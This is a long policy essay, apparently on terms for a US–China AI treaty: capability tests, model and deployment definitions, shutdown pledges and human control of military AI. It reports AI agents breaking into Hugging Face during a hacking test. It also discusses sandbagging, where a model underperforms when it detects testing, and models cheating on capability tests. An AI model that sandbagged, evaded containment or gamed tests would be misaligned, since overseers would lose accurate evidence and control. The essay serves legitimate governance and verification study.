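If a treaty covered every model with a horizon above 40 hours (a working week), GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt by the first figure and covered by the other two. METR does not regard these figures as robust. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the test could not reliably show whether a model exceeds 40 hours.

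A security treaty should probably count cheating on a capability test as success, because a model that finds an unguarded route to its goal has shown the skill that worries the parties. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. If the examiners had only marked them down for leaving the test, their scores would not have shown the most alarming thing they did.

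The software around a model can affect a test result as much as the scoring method does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. On the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for it. Astra got 62.7 percent with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9 percent with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The higher score is more relevant to a treaty about danger, because a determined attacker would build or steal the better software.

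A third condition is how many tokens and attempts the model is allowed. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that a model must attack in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. When the institute let models use 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 10 million, some got up to 59 percent further, with no sign of the gains levelling off. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no staff watching for intruders, so this is weak evidence about a well-defended company. A tester who made fewer attempts might never have seen the model succeed, and it is unclear how a treaty should classify a model that succeeds three times in ten.

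### How many attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all *n* of them is:

*chance of no success = (1 − p)ⁿ*

A model that succeeds at a task 30 percent of the time has a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of failing three attempts in a row, which would wrongly suggest that it cannot do the task. With ten attempts, the chance of failing every time falls to 3 percent.

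| True success rate | No success in 3 attempts | In 10 | In 30 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

If an AI system fails a task ten times in a row, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate on that task is below 26 percent. After 30 straight failures the bound is about 10 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent takes roughly 300.

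Even a low success rate matters because attackers can try again. A model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. Against a real target, early failures may alert the defenders, so the danger is smaller than this suggests. An attacker can avoid alerting them by practising on a copy of the target's software.

### Perplexity

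In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that needs no tools and no repeated attempts. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. The usual figure is the logarithm. For a text of *N* tokens:

*log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(next token)*

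Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began solving important open problems in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, a model's typical probability for the right token is 37 percent at a score of 0.99 and 47 percent at 0.76.

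Pachocki expects another set of new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will pass until they can monitor their models better. About a week later, OpenAI endorsed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future* and also proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed perplexity as "a good candidate for one such metric".

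Perplexity would correct one fault of training compute as a treaty threshold. It usually falls when a better algorithm produces a stronger model from the same number of operations, an improvement that a compute total does not reflect. But perplexity is still a proxy, and Pachocki acknowledges its weaknesses. It does not capture improvements made after the initial training, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do. It was also unclear beforehand which abilities would appear at which value, so a limit of 0.70 would be a guess about danger, much like a limit of 10²⁶ operations.

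The figures are also hard to compare or check. Developers test on different texts, and each token is easier to predict when a developer divides text into smaller ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, noted that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's results because the company measured its own models on its private computer code. The United States and China would need a common text that neither country's developers had trained on, and a way to keep them from training on it later.

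### Low scores that cannot be trusted

A high score is fairly convincing evidence of a capability, because a model cannot break into a hardened browser by accident. A low score is less convincing, because the model may have produced it deliberately. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for a model behaving differently in a test from how it would in real use. Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them.

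OpenAI's framework offers two remedies. Testers can find a way to draw out the hidden ability, for instance by training the model further on similar tasks, or they can assume the highest score the model might plausibly have achieved. The second remedy is cautious but hard to apply between rival governments, since one would have to estimate how much hidden ability the other's model had.

A model can also score low because its testers didn't try hard enough. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or make several attempts and keep the best. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Anthropic missed these steps even though it was testing its own models for its own purposes. A government that wanted its model to stay below a threshold could simply test it with little effort. The best remedy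 is to have the model tested by someone who has a reason to find the ability, or at least to let that person bring extra tools to the test.

Whether to publish the test is another problem. If the parties publish it, developers can train on it, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. If they keep it secret, the government whose model does badly has no reason to trust it. A good test of weapons knowledge may itself be too dangerous to show a rival. For hacking, OpenAI's solution looks promising. Governments can build a fresh test from software flaws that became public after the model finished training. Neither has to reveal anything, because both can read the same public notices, but each test is good for only a short time. Biology has no similar stream of harmless new problems to use for tests.

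Finally, governments may refuse to share test results, because a high score tells a rival how good a country's cyber weapons could be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a partial solution, in which a sealed area of a chip runs only code that both sides have approved. Inspectors would see the result without seeing the model, and could check that the tested model is the one the developer uses. But a determined government may be able to break into today's chips, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of testing immature, so even a perfectly secure test may be unreliable. They add that physical access to a data centre can often replace missing technology.

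The treaty can protect strong results more simply by presuming that every model above a computing threshold is covered and using the test only to exempt harmless ones, which borrows from Glaser's approach to warheads. A government with a dangerous model can then decline the test, accept the obligations and reveal very little.

### A specimen clause

The following clause puts that presumption together with the conditions that changed the scores above. It concerns hacking only, and the numbers are illustrative.

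> 1. A model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations is a covered system unless a test under this article releases it.
> 2. *Task.* Starting with one employee's login and without human help, the model must take over the main server of the network described in Annex A and read a secret code there. Before each test, the testers rebuild the network with software flaws that became public after the model's training ended.
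> 3. *Tools.* The model uses the developer's best software for such tasks and any tools the testers add. The developer switches off refusals and other safeguards. The network is not connected to the internet.
> 4. *Budget.* Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens.
> 5. *Attempts.* The model makes 30 attempts. Testers repeat an attempt only if the equipment fails. An attempt succeeds if the model obtains the code by any means, including by breaking the rules of the test.
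> 6. *Tester.* A team with equal numbers from each party runs the test at a site that both have inspected, and confirms that the model is the one the developer uses.
> 7. *Result.* The test releases the model only if all 30 attempts fail. The release ends after six months or when the developer trains the model further.

The third paragraph asks developers to switch off safeguards because a test of the public version would partly measure its tendency to refuse, which someone who stole the model could remove. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra's published hacking scores came from a version with special access, not the default one.

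The clause does well on the first of the five tests, whether both sides can count in the same way. The model either has the code or does not, so no one has to judge whether an attack was "novel". Most of the clause explains how to measure this. The phrase "the developer's best software" is still loose, since a developer could hand over something mediocre. The clause therefore lets the testers add their own tools.

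The clause handles doubtful cases fairly completely, since it covers models that are untested or that cheat. Its last sentence stops developers from evading coverage by repeating the test. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts has a 4 percent chance of failing all 30, so a developer who could repeat the whole test ten times would have about a one-in-three chance of getting the model released. The test should also be manageable to revise, because the testers renew the software flaws each time and the parties could put the budget and the number of attempts in an annex that a technical committee can change. The budget would need revising as tokens become cheaper and attackers can afford more than 100 million.

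Access to the evidence is the weak point. American and Chinese officials would have to be present together while an unreleased model was tested with its safeguards off, and neither government has offered this. The presumption makes a refusal tolerable as long as the obligations are light, such as keeping records and reporting break-ins. If the treaty instead banned covered models, each government would need low scores to keep its own models legal, and would have a strong incentive to arrange them.

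The clause also misses some dangerous models. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts would have about a three in four chance of being released, and one trained with less than 10²⁴ operations would not be tested at all. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would also be released. To cover it, the drafters would need a separate clause and a biology task that testers can safely let a model complete and whose success is as easy to recognise as a stolen code.

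## Deciding what counts as one system and when it is deployed

The specimen hacking test exempts a model only until its developer trains it further, and the testers must confirm that they have the model the developer uses. Neither rule works unless both governments can tell one model from another. They also need to agree on what "uses" means, because a company may run a model for months before offering it to customers.

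### Models, systems, versions and copies

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with the instructions for calculating with them. Engineers make a new version when they change the weights. Duplicating the file only adds a copy of the same version, and a company with millions of users may run thousands of copies at once. A system is what people use. It consists of one or more models with an interface such as a chat window, and often includes standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters, a memory and tools.

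Official definitions often blur these distinctions. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and technical documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models. Most of the official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the world outside the system, much as a weather model represents the atmosphere. By 2024 it mainly described a model as the core component that turns inputs into outputs, though the same document contains several descriptions that conflict with this one.

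Two current laws show how the terms "system" and "model" can be confused. *Article 3* of the AI Act (European Commission) defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) uses nearly the same words to define an "artificial intelligence model". A negotiator who borrowed one term from each law would have two terms for the same thing and no way to distinguish a model from a system.

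Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that everything else belongs to the system. Under this definition, an adapter, a small add-on file of trained numbers that changes how a model behaves, is part of the model. The system prompt and any database the model searches belong to the system. Filters that block dangerous requests are harder to classify because many are themselves trained. Sun and colleagues count some trained filters as parts of a model, but elsewhere they treat filters as parts of the system.

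This narrow definition of a model suits an inspector because a file is easy to identify. A developer can compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the weights, and changing even one number in the file produces a different hash. Testers could compare hashes to confirm that the file they tested is the one on the developer's servers. But a different hash does not prove that the model is meaningfully different. If an engineer rounds every weight slightly to save memory, the hash changes completely but the model behaves almost as before.

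The danger, however, depends on the whole system. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model with different software around it. A Chinese court has already had to distinguish a model from the system built on it. In September 2025 it convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the underlying model could already write such text. As Sun and colleagues recount, the court looked instead at how the developers had changed the system prompt and configured the safety settings.

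A treaty could therefore identify a covered system by its weights and judge its abilities by the most capable system the developer has built around them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would then count as one system for each different weights file they used, and they may all have used the same one.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

Developers usually keep changing a model after they first train it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its "large pre-training run", the foundational run that builds its general capabilities, as quoted in Clifford Chance's *Is the AI act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025). Smaller experiments may come before this run and fine-tuning after it. Further work by the same developer normally counts as part of the same model.

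For changes by other companies, the Commission uses the one-third rule described earlier. The rule is hard to apply when nobody outside the original developer knows the model's training compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission expects few current modifications to pass the one-third mark. The rule also measures the wrong thing for a security agreement, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, while a much larger amount may only improve its Portuguese.

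Sun and colleagues discuss two alternative ways to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one. One compares the modified model's behaviour with the original's. The other sorts modifications by type, so that a new system prompt is insubstantial and large-scale retraining is substantial. Sun and colleagues object that the second method only shifts the disagreement to what counts as "substantial". They leave open when a modification produces a new model.

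California's rule has a different gap. SB 53 counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so if a small firm downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and briefly fine-tunes it, the result is a "frontier model". But a "frontier developer" must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The firm used far less, so the law seems to leave the new version without a frontier developer, unless a court also attributes the original run to the firm.

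Gradual changes cause problems even within one company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, imagine a system that its developer assesses in January and then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be able to do much more, though no single change looked important. Suppose a rule sets a threshold at a third of the original training compute, and each weekly update uses 1 percent. The updates will cross the threshold in the thirty-fourth week if they are added together, but never if each is counted separately.

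A family rule would avoid most of these arguments by covering every version descended from the weights of a covered model, whoever made the changes. Officials would no longer have to decide whether a modified version is new. They would still need to know when to repeat a capability test, and the treaty could settle that by listing the events that require one: any further training, access to new tools, a larger inference budget, or the passing of six months. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already treats additional tools and more inference compute as possible reasons to update a safety report, according to Kwon and Casper, but it lets the developer judge whether the change is material.

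The family rule would cause false alarms. For example, a clinic that adapted a covered model to summarise patients' notes would then have a covered system. Such cases are acceptable only if the duties on covered systems are light. The rule would also miss distilled models, because they inherit none of their parent models' weights.

### Three legal meanings of deployment

The AI Act has two terms for when a product enters use. "Placing on the market" means making a system or a general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Putting into service can therefore include internal use, but the term applies to systems, not to models on their own.

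According to an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If a company in Paris connects its own unreleased model to its programmers' tools, the combination is a system that the company has supplied for its own use. The model therefore counts as placed on the market even though no customer has seen it.

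The AI Act makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that this exception does not extend to models with systemic risk. On this reading, the Act covers internal use of the models that worry governments most.

But the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. A company that uses a model to write code for its successor could claim that this use is development. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exclusion as ending when a model is first deployed, even if only internally. Kwon and Casper add that a separate exemption for scientific research should not protect work on commercial models. These arguments seem sound, but no court has tested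 them. Pistillo (2025) still calls the question open in the May 2026 update of *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary.

SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Deployment triggers a public report. A large developer must also explain how it reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

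The law does not define "extensively", so a company could deny that the word covers fifty engineers using a model for a year or ten thousand agents running on it for one night. Kwon and Casper found the same gap in New York's RAISE Act. That act will also require large developers to register with the state, so officials will know which companies to ask but not which models those companies have. A federal bill from September 2025 is weaker still on this point because its main enforcement power applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

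The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it at once. Article 3 exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Making the exemption depend on a test's possible effects instead of on whether anyone has released the model is an advantage. But the developer has to foresee those effects, and outsiders who don't know about the test cannot dispute the developer's judgement. The convention also has broad exceptions for national security and defence.

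A US–China agreement could not simply borrow the European terms, because the two countries have no common market on which to place an AI system. SB 53's distinction between the developer and third parties would work better, since it depends on who has access to the system, which customers can often confirm.

### What outsiders can see

New START inspectors could check whether a missile was deployed by looking into its silo, but an AI model can be in several stages at once. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use while still training the model, and more staff began using it over time. A drafter therefore has to assign a status to each copy, or give the model the status of its most widely available copy.

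Satellite images can show a large data centre, and its power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips it holds, but neither reliably shows whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Only the developer knows when a training run began, how far it has gone and whether an early snapshot of the model already has a dangerous skill. Capability evaluations are even harder to detect, since outsiders usually learn of one only if the developer invites them, publishes the results or loses control of the test.

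Internal deployment is the hardest stage for outsiders to observe. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to have used Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them. Pistillo takes these facts from documents the companies published, but a developer might publish no such document for a model it never released. Staff may also use a riskier version than customers get. Kwon and Casper report that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may be able to change the company's code or start training runs.

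Once a developer releases a model to selected customers, those customers can describe what it does, although their contracts may forbid it. After a general release, anyone can test the model, and researchers, journalists and competitors will do so. They still cannot see the weights, so a company could replace the model and keep the same name. Outsiders could send the same questions every week and look for changes in the answers, but a changed answer might come from a new filter or system prompt rather than a new model.

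Open-weight releases are the easiest to check because anyone can download the file, compute its hash and see when it appeared. Clifford Chance gives a model's first upload to a public repository as an example of placing it on the EU market. But after the upload, even the developer does not know how many copies exist or what people have done to them.

Withdrawing an AI system only partly reverses its deployment. Under the AI Act, withdrawing a system means keeping it from reaching further customers, and recalling it means getting it back from those who have it or disabling it for them. Neither requires the developer to delete the weights. The public can tell when a service becomes unavailable, but not whether the developer's staff have stopped using the model.

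### Why release is too late

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, not serving customers. If a treaty covered only released products, the duty to warn another government might depend on whether OpenAI had already released the underlying model, which made no difference to Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI had released it, the company could argue that a copy set up for a test was not the released product. Such a treaty also would not have covered GPT-6 Astra during the weeks in August when OpenAI could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level, because OpenAI did not begin releasing it until September.

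The existing texts would treat a break-in during testing inconsistently. The AI Act excludes testing from its scope, except for "testing in real-world conditions", which it defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. If an agent reached the real world by accidentally escaping a simulation, its developer could say that the company was never conducting such a test. SB 53 would not treat the test as deployment, though its incident form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The Council of Europe's exemption might not protect a developer that tested hacking agents with a possible route to the internet, but a developer that believed the test was isolated would have thought the exemption applied.

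The argument for waiting until release is that developers run many experiments that come to nothing, and reporting each one would overwhelm officials with paperwork and expose trade secrets. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that covering too much could discourage legitimate research. A computing threshold removes most of this burden, because few experiments come near 10²⁴ operations. One serious break-in is enough to show that an exemption for isolated tests stops working when the isolation fails, although it cannot show how often tests go wrong.

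The better rule starts coverage when a developer begins a training run it expects to exceed the threshold, and uses deployment status only to add duties. During training and testing, the developer would keep logs and report break-ins. Internal deployment could add regular summaries, and release could add a public report. A model whose status was misjudged would then carry the wrong duties but would still be covered.

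The definition of internal deployment would still need a number in place of "extensively". The threshold could be a billion tokens of output a month for any purpose other than training or testing the model. This figure is illustrative. Companies have good reason to log such totals because computing is expensive. Checking the total would require access to the logs, which an auditor might have but a foreign government might not.

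### Missiles without targets

After a dangerous incident, governments might want a promise that a model will stay switched off. The United States and Russia made a similar promise about missiles on 14 January 1994, when Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would order the "detargeting" of their strategic nuclear missiles by 30 May. Their declaration, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), said that the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces day to day as if they were adversaries. The United States and China exchanged a similar pledge in 1998.

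In practice, crews removed the target data from some missiles and aimed others at the open ocean. Most types of American missile held no target data. The older Minuteman III's computer needed a constant alignment reference, so crews aimed it at ocean areas. Kristensen reports that crews could reverse these changes in seconds to minutes. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* reports that Russian analysts complained at the time that nobody could verify the changes. Neither side let outsiders confirm the new settings, and a missile's target can't be seen from outside.

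The pledge still had some value, because an accidental launch would be less disastrous if the missile had no target in the other country, as The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort* pointed out. But the pledge did little against a government that intended to cheat. A stronger measure might have been to remove the warheads, which takes time and has a result that inspectors can look for. In 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would do this with missiles aimed at NATO countries, but his aides quickly corrected him, saying that he meant only that the missiles would no longer be targeted at those countries, the Arms Control Association reported.

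A pledge to switch off a model would have the same weaknesses as detargeting. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. They fit on an ordinary portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second link could send them to another data centre in about nine minutes. A developer could stop the model while inspectors watched and restart it elsewhere soon after they left. If the developer kept its pledge, switching off the model would still prevent accidents, such as the model breaking into other computer systems.

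The equivalent of removing the warheads would be to put every declared copy of the weights in sealed storage that neither side could open alone. Inspectors could tell from the seals whether anyone had used those copies, but could not rule out undeclared ones. Even destroying every copy might gain little time. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in less than ten days if the developer had kept the data and code.

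A pledge to switch off a named data centre would be easier to check, because electricity meters and heat sensors can show whether a building is running, and inspectors don't need to know which model it contains. But the shutdown would also stop everything else running on those chips, including harmless services, and would not affect copies of the model in other buildings.

### Definitions for each status

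The definitions below combine the most usable parts of these texts with the rules suggested above. A model has the status of its most widely available copy, but the duties for every other stage it is in still apply.

| Status | Definition | Evidence open to an outside verifier | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer has begun a run that it expects to exceed the computing threshold, or is changing the weights of a covered model | Size and power use of the data centre; the developer's declaration | What the chips are computing |
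| Evaluation | Copies run only so that testers can assess them | Reports from outside testers; traces of an escape | Whether the test is isolated; whether staff also use the model for work |
| Internal deployment | Copies produce more than a billion tokens a month for purposes other than training or testing the model | Usage logs, if an auditor may read them; reports from staff | Missing logs; models that the developer has not declared |
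| Limited release | Selected third parties can use the model for purposes other than developing or evaluating it | Customers' accounts and contracts | Customers bound to silence |
| General release | Any member of the public can use the model, paid or free | Answers to test questions | Which version is answering |
| Open weights | Anyone can download the weights | The file, its hash and the upload date | How many copies exist and how people have changed them |
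| Withdrawal | The developer has ended all outside access that it controls | Failed requests; former customers | Continued internal use; copies that others downloaded |
| Switched off | No copy is running, and all declared copies are in jointly sealed storage | Intact seals; inspection of named sites | Undeclared copies; retraining |

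## Defining human control in military decisions

A promise that people will control military decisions depends on what a person did or thought before a weapon fired, which is even harder to observe than a model's deployment status. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi made a promise of this kind in November 2026.

### The Shenzhen understanding and the nuclear statement

Bessent described the promise to CNBC on 20 November, just after returning from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of it: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

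These would be three different rules in a treaty. The first covers every decision, including those made by a program that schedules fuel deliveries. The second implies that AI may take minor actions alone. The third applies only to the start of an operation, so a general could order a campaign and then let drones choose their own targets for a month. None of them defines "involved", and "major" has no threshold, just as "heavy" had none in 1972.

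VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. A drafter therefore has one American official's spoken summary and no written Chinese wording to compare it with.

An earlier promise is narrower and firmer. When President Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments' written accounts said the leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers only that decision, which a head of state would normally make, so nobody has to work out whether it is "major".

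But the 2024 statement did not define "control" either. Suppose an AI system reads radar data, warns a president of incoming missiles and recommends a reply within six minutes. A president who accepts the recommendation has formally kept control of the decision. The United States had already gone further on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision, as well as for carrying it out. The statement with China does not mention the information on which a leader decides.

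### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have worked on the wider problem since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* covers the group's history.

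For most of that time two phrases competed. Campaigners and many governments wanted "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from a 2012 Pentagon directive. Control suggests that someone can steer or stop the weapon, whereas judgment may end before launch. A commander who decides that a drone is suitable for a certain valley has exercised judgment, even if nobody can call the drone back. Readers must decide for themselves what counts as "meaningful" or "appropriate", and an "appropriate" level could be very low.

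By December 2025 the group had a provisional compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) applied it to any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. A weapon still met the definition if an operator had only set the target parameters beforehand. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the drafters added this point after restoring the word "identify", because some feared that the word would narrow the definition.

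The group finished its work in early September 2026 and adopted a non-binding report by consensus. Delegates changed the text heavily in the last week, and three of their arguments show how much a few words can matter.

One was whether to define a weapon by its purpose or its abilities. The chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the words "is capable of" governed the whole definition, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The designer's purpose is therefore irrelevant. An air-defence battery with an automatic mode counts as an autonomous weapon even if its crew approves every shot by hand.

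Countries also argued over an exception for weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a Korean participant, reports that Pakistan, Brazil, Austria and others wanted "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan's delegate feared that a "specific group" could be defined by a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, and that the rules would then not cover a machine that chose its victims by that profile. The original wording survived. It resembles a phrase in the Pentagon's directive, which classes a weapon as only semi-autonomous if it attacks "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

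In den Bosch tried to close the gap by reading an explanation into the record. He said the exception covers a group that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, but not a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. No delegation objected when he invited comments, so his explanation carries more weight than a one-sided statement would. Turkey, however, added that it regarded the whole definition as descriptive and open to later revision.

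The third change reordered the compromise phrase from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". "Human" can describe both nouns in the first version but only judgment in the second, so the control could come from a machine. Egypt's delegate objected that a government might claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device. China, Brazil, Pakistan, Ireland and Norway wanted to keep the original word order, while the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea supported the new one. The new order stayed, but Ireland and Norway secured an extra sentence under which people must, whatever form the control takes, judge which measures the laws of war require and carry them out.

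The last-minute edits also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* relayed a claim by the Washington Post's anonymous sources that negotiators had also deleted a requirement for a person to review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The December draft asked for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly regarding how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. The sources may have meant this provision, since the draft did not explicitly require a person to review targets.

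Some of the edits weakened the text, but one was meant to make it clearer. In den Bosch said he had used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Still, an engineer could not tell from either word how large a change to a weapon has to be to count.

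### The November review conference

The report went to a five-day review conference in Geneva, which ended early on Saturday 21 November. Governments gave the expert group two more years to write an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate one. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations in Geneva would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Other accounts say the word was "elaborate".

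The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia led the resistance and the American delegates looked for a compromise, according to the Guardian's account, relayed in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The Americans also told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week. China expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. The United States and China, which had reportedly just agreed on human control, therefore differed on whether to make such a rule binding.

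### Approving, limiting and stopping

Much of the dispute comes from using the term human control for three different rules. It can mean that a person must approve each strike, that a person must set limits beforehand within which the weapon chooses its targets, or only that a person must be able to stop the weapon. The December draft combined parts of the last two. It called for limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks, and for a way to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner".

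Suppose a battery of anti-aircraft missiles guards a port. At two in the morning an officer puts it in automatic mode until six. He limits it to objects that come within 30 kilometres, fly below 1,000 metres and move faster than 200 metres per second. At ten past three the radar picks up eight such objects 24 kilometres away, flying at 240 metres per second. At that speed they would reach the port in 100 seconds. The battery fires its first interceptor after 15 seconds and destroys all eight. A sergeant at the console can press a button to stop further launches, but she does not.

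The table gives the result under each rule, with three variations on the same night.

| Version of the engagement | A person approves each strike | A person sets limits in advance | A person can stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The sergeant must approve, and approves all eight with one click | Unclear | Passes | Passes |
| Nobody is at the console | Fails | Passes | Fails |
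| The officer sets no limits, but the sergeant watches | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The sergeant would have had about 12 seconds to approve each strike, and less in practice because the interceptors need time to reach their targets. A rule requiring separate approval for each strike would therefore either leave the port badly defended or lead the sergeant to approve all eight without properly assessing them. Governments that rely on automatic air defences would probably insist on an exception for them.

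The pass for advance limits is generous, because the officer set no limit on the number of attacks, which was on the December draft's list. The draft also gave no figures, so an officer who allowed a radius of 500 kilometres for a whole year would also meet the requirement. The sergeant had 15 seconds to stop the action before the first launch, and her button cannot stop interceptors already in the air. A usable rule would need a minimum warning time and a maximum number of weapons per operator.

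Bessent's wording gives no clear answer for any version in the table. The officer who switched on the battery was "involved" in all of them. Whether the action was "major" may depend on what the eight objects turn out to be. If they are unmanned drones, few people would call the interception major, but if one is a foreign aircraft with a crew, it could start a war. The parties might not know which until they found the wreckage.

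American doctrine seems to be moving from having humans approve actions towards having them stop actions that AI has started. Targeting guidance that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes current practice as "a human initiates actions" and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the guidance is about the future and the official was referring only to "critical" decisions, which could leave many others without a human. The Pentagon was also due to give Trump an update of its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days of a June memorandum, but it had not published one by late September.

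### What evidence could show compliance

Another government would struggle to check compliance even if the rule were exact. The battery looks the same from outside in manual and automatic mode, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often does not show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

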